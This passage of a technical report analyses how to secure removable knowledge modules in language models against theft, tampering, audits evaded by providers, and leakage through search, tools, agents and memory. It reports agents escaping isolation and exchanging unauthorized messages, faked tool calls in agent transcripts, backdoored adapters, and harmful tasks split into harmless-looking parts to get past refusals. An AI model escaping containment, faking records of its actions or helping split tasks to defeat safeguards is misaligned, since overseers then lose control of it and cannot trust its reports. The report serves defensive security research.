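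Whether a module still works after the shared layers are updated probably depends on the size of the update. After a little instruction tuning, the shared layers would produce slightly different vectors, and the module might still work fairly well. A model retrained from a new random start would arrange its vectors differently. A number that helped represent proteins in the old model might represent dates in the new one, so the module would respond to meaningless patterns. Consistent with this, experts trained without a common frozen reference in the FlexOlmo experiments diverged too much to combine easily.

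To find out whether a stolen module is still useful after the shared model is updated, a tester could attach it to the new shared model and measure its benefit, first as it is and then after a small amount of fine-tuning. Giving a randomly initialised module the same fine-tuning would show whether the stolen one provides a head start. If the stolen module needs one million tokens of fine-tuning to work again and the randomly initialised one needs 40 million to reach the same level, the stolen module is still useful despite the update.

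If old modules worked poorly with an updated shared model, the developer would also have to retrain and retest every restricted module after each major update. The poor fit would not stop a thief who already has the old shared model from continuing to use it.

### Altered and mislabelled modules

Someone who can change files on the provider's servers, such as an employee or an outside supplier of modules, could replace an approved module. The simplest change is a false label. If the file listed as the specialist-code module contains the virology module, the gate will switch on virology for every customer approved for code, and the log will record each request as properly authorised.

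An altered module could also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a secret trigger. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues show how well a trained model can hide an ability until the input contains the right text, and an attacker could train an adapter to do the same. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger, so a good score can't prove that a module is the approved one.

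Even an adapter trained with no bad intent can weaken a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. A developer who uses circuit breaking to suppress leftover virology knowledge would therefore need to retest the model with each new adapter attached.

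### Signed manifests and weight fingerprints

To detect altered files, the developer can sign a manifest of the approved ones. The check takes four steps:

1. The developer computes a cryptographic checksum of each file. Nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same checksum.
2. The manifest records each checksum with the module's subject, its version and the checksum of the shared model it was tested with.
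3. The developer signs the manifest with a secret key kept away from the servers.
4. Before loading a module, the server verifies the signature, recomputes the checksums and rejects the module if anything differs.

Recording the subject prevents the false-label attack, as long as the gate takes its labels from the signed manifest. Recording the shared model's checksum prevents an operator from accidentally attaching a module to an untested version of that model.

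Huang and Singh store a fingerprint of the frozen public model (a checksum of its weights) with each set of restricted experts. After reloading the experts, the system must reproduce the saved fingerprint and pass short trials with approved requests, denied requests, missing permissions and mixed batches. These checks cover the gate's behaviour as well as the files' contents, but Huang and Singh did not test them against deliberate tampering.

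A signature shows only that the developer approved a file. If an employee put a backdoor into the module before signing, the altered module would pass. An old module that the developer had withdrawn over a flaw would also pass, unless the server checked for the latest version. An attacker could also change the server's memory after it loads the right file, or replace the program that does the checking. Testers should try each of these failures. Even a legitimate change, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, alters the model's numbers and therefore its checksum, so the developer has to test and sign the compressed version separately.

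A checksum can't identify a stolen module that the thief has modified even slightly. A similarity fingerprint measures how closely two sets of weights match. One simple version is the cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

where u and v are the two modules' weights written as long lists. It is 1 if the lists are identical. For two unrelated random lists of 49.2 million numbers that average zero, it would typically be within about 0.00014 of zero, so a similarity of even 0.01 would be strong evidence of copying. Real weights aren't completely random, and testers would have to find the normal range by comparing modules trained independently. A thief can also reorder the neurons without changing what the module does, so the tester has to match them up before making the comparison. The method also requires access to the suspect weights, which a thief who only sells answers won't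 provide.

### Checking which configuration a provider serves

A provider could pass every test and later serve something else. It might update the shared model, compress the weights to save money, or leave a module on for the wrong customers by mistake. Outside auditors usually can't inspect the weights, so they have to rely on the service's answers.

Comparing answers for exact matches would raise many false alarms, as Huang and Singh's transcripts showed. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers statistically, against either a trusted copy of the approved configuration or results recorded when testers approved it.

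Suppose the shared model answers 36% of a set of virology questions correctly with the module off and 70% with it on. The auditor asks the public service 50 of these questions and raises an alarm if the service gets 27 or more right. If the questions are independent, this rule has less than a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and less than a 1% chance of missing a module that is always on.

A module that is on for only some requests is much harder to detect. If a fault switches it on for 1% of public requests, the expected score rises from 36% to 36.34%. The auditor would need more than 100,000 questions to detect that difference reliably. The auditor could find the fault much sooner from a log of which modules ran, but would have to trust the provider's log or be able to verify it.

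Some services return the probability of each token as well as the text, which allows a more sensitive test. The auditor can send the same virology passages to the live service and the trusted copy and compare the probabilities. These can vary slightly even when the configuration hasn't changed, so the auditor first has to measure that normal variation. The auditor should then be able to detect a module that substantially improves predictions with far fewer requests than a question test would take.

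A dishonest provider could recognise the audit questions and send them to the approved configuration. Auditors can make this harder by asking new questions from ordinary customer accounts, spreading them over time and mixing them with everyday requests. Auditors can also use hardware attestation, in which a security component in the server signs a record of the software the server loaded. If that software also verifies the model files, the auditor gets evidence about the configuration without relying on the model's answers. The auditor still has to trust the hardware and confirm that customers' requests go to the attested machines.

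## Search tools, agents and other models

A service can run exactly the modules its testers approved and still give the public restricted knowledge. The gate controls which weights are used for a request, but a language model also uses the text it receives. If a search tool returns a paper on how a virus enters cells, the shared model can read and explain that paper even with the virology module off.

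The knowledge can come from search results and documents, specialised programs, other models, or files that somebody saved while the module was on. An agent, a model that calls tools and carries out a task in many steps, may use all of these in a single task.

### Search results and documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models could use text on a subject they had not learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the papers that had supplied their filter's terms. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question and the possible answers. In the open-book version, they also saw the abstract.

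When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering had removed facts about hazardous biology but not the ability to understand text containing them.

This reading test was easy because the researchers supplied the right abstract, so the models never had to search, choose between sources or combine several papers. A filtered model might do much worse on a problem whose solution is spread over twenty papers. But the tested models were small and had no instruction tuning, so a current assistant would probably make better use of what it reads.

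Filtered models that had also been trained with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the abstract. A developer could therefore add circuit breaking to the shared model, but would have to turn it off for the vaccine laboratory, which needs help with such papers. All the defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and then supplied the abstract, both of which anyone with the weights can do.

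The open-book result suggests another way to serve approved users. O'Brien and colleagues note that the provider of a hosted model could keep dual-use documents in a database that only trusted users' requests can search. The provider could add or withdraw a paper without any training, and could log which papers each user's requests retrieved. However, the model would have to read the papers again for every request, and a prompt may not have room for what a module learns from thousands of them. A developer could test both approaches, and would have little reason to train the module if the shared model with the database did as well as the model with the module on.

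### Programs that do the restricted step

A model may not need restricted knowledge if it can use a program that applies that knowledge. For example, a security scanner can find a weakness in a web server even if the model using it lacks knowledge of how the weakness works. The model only has to choose the program, give it valid input and interpret the result.

These are general skills, which the shared model probably keeps. For example, when Huang and Singh switched off the restricted experts in Qwen, it still used ordinary tools correctly more than half the time.

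Some specialised programs, such as those that design proteins, are AI models themselves. Removing virology from a language model doesn't change what these programs can do, so their developers have to restrict them separately. AISI's results with fine-tuned protein models suggest that restricting them will be difficult once the weights are public.

A program may supply only some of the abilities the shared model lacks. Suppose a task has five steps, and the shared model can do three of them. If a scanner does the fourth but the fifth requires the module, the task still fails. Testers therefore need to know which steps each tool can perform, as well as whether the whole task succeeds.

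### Tasks divided among models

A user can also divide a harmful task into requests that look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines such a division formally. If h is the harmful goal and q₁ to qₙ are the requests, then

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₙ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

where ⊨ means "amounts to". All the requests together amount to the harmful goal, but no single one does.

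An early experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) divided tasks between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that often doesn't. Each of the 300 tasks called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a harmless version of the program, and Llama 2 70B, an open model, then added the flaw. Together, the models succeeded on 43% of the tasks, but neither exceeded 3.3% alone, even when the researchers divided the task into steps. Another language model judged success, so the figures are approximate.

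The gain depended on which weaker model was used. Mistral 7B succeeded on 24% of the tasks on its own and 50% with Opus, while Llama 2 13B succeeded on only 4% with Opus.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, applied the idea to biology. They selected 50 multiple-choice questions that safety-trained models refused and weak open models usually got wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3% of the time. When a weak model split each question into parts, sent them to GPT-5 and assembled an answer from the replies, the score rose to 45–51%, depending on the method. GPT-5 scored 1.3% mostly because it refused to answer, so the weak model's own score, which was close to guessing, is a better baseline.

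Dividing questions that the strong model was willing to answer lowered its score. This suggests that division works by getting past refusals and doesn't give the model new knowledge. If the shared model doesn't know a fact about a virus, dividing the question won't help. But the shared model will still answer the parts about chemistry, statistics or programming, and a second model can supply the virology. A removable module therefore protects best when no other available model has the missing knowledge. None of these studies tested a modular model, so it is unknown how much more protection a removable module gives than refusals do.

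Agents increase the risk because they can act on each request. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents in a simulated workplace on 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole, and completed at most 2.8%. When the same tasks were divided into parts, those six agents refused some part of only 6% to 17% of them and completed 43% to 68%. A weak model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks, so willingness alone was not enough to complete them.

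Operators can look for divided tasks by examining everything a user has asked instead of one prompt at a time. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, keeping each user's most suspicious prompts together raised one detector's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. False alarms rose when harmful users also sent many ordinary prompts. The operator must also link each user's requests, which is easier when the user is a verified laboratory than when the user is a member of the public who can open several accounts or use several companies' models. *Magnet* (2026), which tested divided tasks on nine models, notes that many safety mechanisms keep no record from one session to the next.

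### Memory, files and saved answers

Suppose a virologist at the vaccine laboratory uses the module to write a research plan, and the agent saves the plan in a folder that the whole company can read. A colleague without virology access then asks the same agent to summarise the folder. The gate keeps the module off, but the shared model still summarises the plan.

An agent can complete a task over several sessions by saving its work in files. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after each part of a divided task, so later parts could build only on changes that earlier parts had made to files, databases and other systems. Most agents still finished many of the tasks.

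An assistant's long-term memory can leak in the same way. If the assistant keeps notes on each user, a virologist whose permission has expired may still get answers based on notes from the approved project. Some services also store finished answers and reuse them for similar questions. Both the notes and the stored answers need permission labels, as do the attention caches inside the serving system.

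Agents may also find channels that nobody meant them to have. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent review found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged unauthorized messages through an internal store for software packages. Isolation depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and data, so no restriction on the model's weights could have guaranteed it.

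Operators can limit such leaks with information-flow control, an older security method that tracks where data came from. In its simplest form, a file's label is

label = modules on when the session wrote it ∪ labels of everything the session had read

A session may open the file only if its user has permission for every item in the label. The virologist's plan would carry the label "virology". If a later session used both the plan and the company's private code to write a report, the report's label would list both virology and the private code, and someone approved only for virology could not open it.

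This rule also restricts harmless files. A meeting schedule that an agent wrote during a virology session would get the virology label, so other staff would have to ask an authorised person to remove the label before they could see the schedule. If such requests became routine, someone would eventually remove the label from a file that needed it. An operator can reduce these requests by using separate sessions for ordinary office work.

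### Permissions for tools and agents

Huang and Singh require separate authorisation for tools, document retrieval and any action the model's answers lead to. Permission to use knowledge is different from permission to act on it. The vaccine laboratory may need the virology module to plan an experiment, but if a tool orders synthetic DNA, the operator can't undo the real-world effects by switching the module off.

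Each tool should check the user's permission itself, using the same trusted metadata as the gate. If a restricted database accepts every request from the model, a member of the public can search it by persuading the model to send a query. If the database relies on the model to report whether the user has approval, a false claim in the prompt may be enough to gain access.

An agent that acts for an approved user can also give restricted help to people who aren't approved. Suppose the laboratory's agent answers its email, and a stranger writes to ask for virology advice. If the agent replies with the module on, the stranger gets help that only the laboratory was approved to receive. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that others can trick into misusing its rights. Hidden instructions in a web page or document can trick an agent in the same way.

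To prevent this, the operator can limit each step to

rights for the step = rights of the person who asked ∩ rights the task needs

The stranger has no right to the module, so the agent answers with it off. When several people will see the result, the agent should have only the rights that they all share. Suppose a virologist approved for virology and private code is in a group chat with a contractor approved only for private code. The agent could use the private code there, but not the virology module.

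These limits must also apply when one agent passes a task to another. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied a system in which one model plans the work and another carries it out. Dividing the task hid the user's intent from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which then refused less often. An agent that sees only a fragment can't judge whether the whole task is legitimate, so the operator's software should attach the original user's permissions to every fragment. An agent may reduce those permissions when it passes work on, but it must not add to them.

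The same study found that when agents based on Claude 4.5 models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. They may therefore not refuse a task that becomes harmful later. Tools should check permissions at every call, which also lets an operator stop an agent mid-task when its user's approval expires.

### A test with and without tools

To find out how much a module still matters once the model has tools, testers can run the same tasks under four conditions. The invented figures below give the share of tasks that people complete with the model's help:

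| | Module off | Module on | Gain from the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| With tools | 55% | 70% | 15 points |

Switching the module off prevents two thirds of the successes when the model has no tools, but only about a fifth when it has them. A developer who tested the model without tools and then released it to the public with a search engine would greatly overstate the protection.

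The difference between the two gains measures how the tools change the module's value:

(70 − 55) − (60 − 20) = −25 points

A negative result means the tools partly replace the module. With 200 independent tasks in each condition, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Tools can also make a module more valuable, since someone who knows virology can search for information about it more effectively. Suppose instead that people complete 20% of the tasks with neither tools nor the module, 25% with tools only, 30% with the module only and 70% with both. The module then adds 10 percentage points without tools and 45 with them. A test without tools would therefore understate what an approved user gains and what a thief could do with a stolen account.

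"Tools" should mean the tools the public service offers. Testers can add them one at a time to find which ones replace the module, and use a saved copy of the web so the results don't change from week to week. Repeating the test with a filtered model would show how much of the 55% depends on virology left in the shared weights.

A success rate doesn't show where the missing knowledge came from, so testers also need detailed records:

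| What to record | Where | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, with inputs, results and permissions | At each tool | A program performed the restricted step |
| Sources retrieved, with the passages the model received | At the search service | The answer was already in a document |
| Data passed between sessions, with labels | In files, memory and saved answers | Material came from a session with the module on |
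| Success at each step and for the whole task | In the finished work | Some steps still fail without the module |

An agent's own account of its actions isn't reliable enough for this purpose. According to *Agentic process evidence*, the review of the July incident found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A record kept by the tool would show that those calls never arrived.

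Testers should likewise judge success by the result. Kothamasu and colleagues used fixed rules for about three quarters of their checks, such as whether a file or database entry existed. They also counted refusals separately from failed attempts. When agents failed to complete a divided task, between 68% and 97% of the failures came from mistakes in carrying it out, which a more capable agent might not make.

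### Does search make the restriction pointless?

One objection to withholding virology knowledge from a model is that anyone can look it up. Brown and colleagues provide some support for this objection, finding that web searches and open models without safeguards were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. O'Brien and colleagues add that when a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could usually do the same, so the model offers limited extra help.

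The objection is weak when the knowledge isn't public, because a search engine won't find a company's private code or a laboratory's unpublished results unless somebody has leaked them. For published science, the usual reply is that a person who finds the relevant papers still has to combine many sources, acquire tacit skill (know-how learned by doing) and finish in a reasonable time.

The best evidence is about combining sources. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a hazardous area of chemistry, training an open model on a stronger model's harmless answers closed about 39% of the capability gap between the two models, while training on textbooks did little. A capable model's explanations can therefore be more useful than public texts on the same subject. But this also weakens the case for the module,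 because a restricted model might still give the answers that helped.

The 50 biology questions that Brown and colleagues chose show that weak open models fail on some questions. When choosing the questions, the researchers did not check whether a person with a search engine could answer them.

There is less evidence about tacit skill, because none of these experiments had people carry out laboratory work. Transformer reports that AISI found AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, which suggests that models can convey some practical skill. The finding doesn't show how much of that help would disappear with a virology module switched off, since advice on handling equipment or finding a mistake may come from general laboratory knowledge.

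The argument from speed is plausible but also untested here, because none of these studies timed people working with and without a restricted module. Even if search eventually supplies all the missing information, the operator of a hosted service can see which papers an agent retrieves and block some of them.

A fifth test group, people with a search engine but no model, would address the objection directly. If they complete 50% of the tasks, the shared model with tools, at 55%, adds only 5 points, and the module adds another 15, which is most of what the AI contributes. If they complete only 10%, the shared model with tools adds 45 points and the module adds 15. The developer would then have to restrict the tools or the shared model as well, because most of the added risk would remain with the module off.
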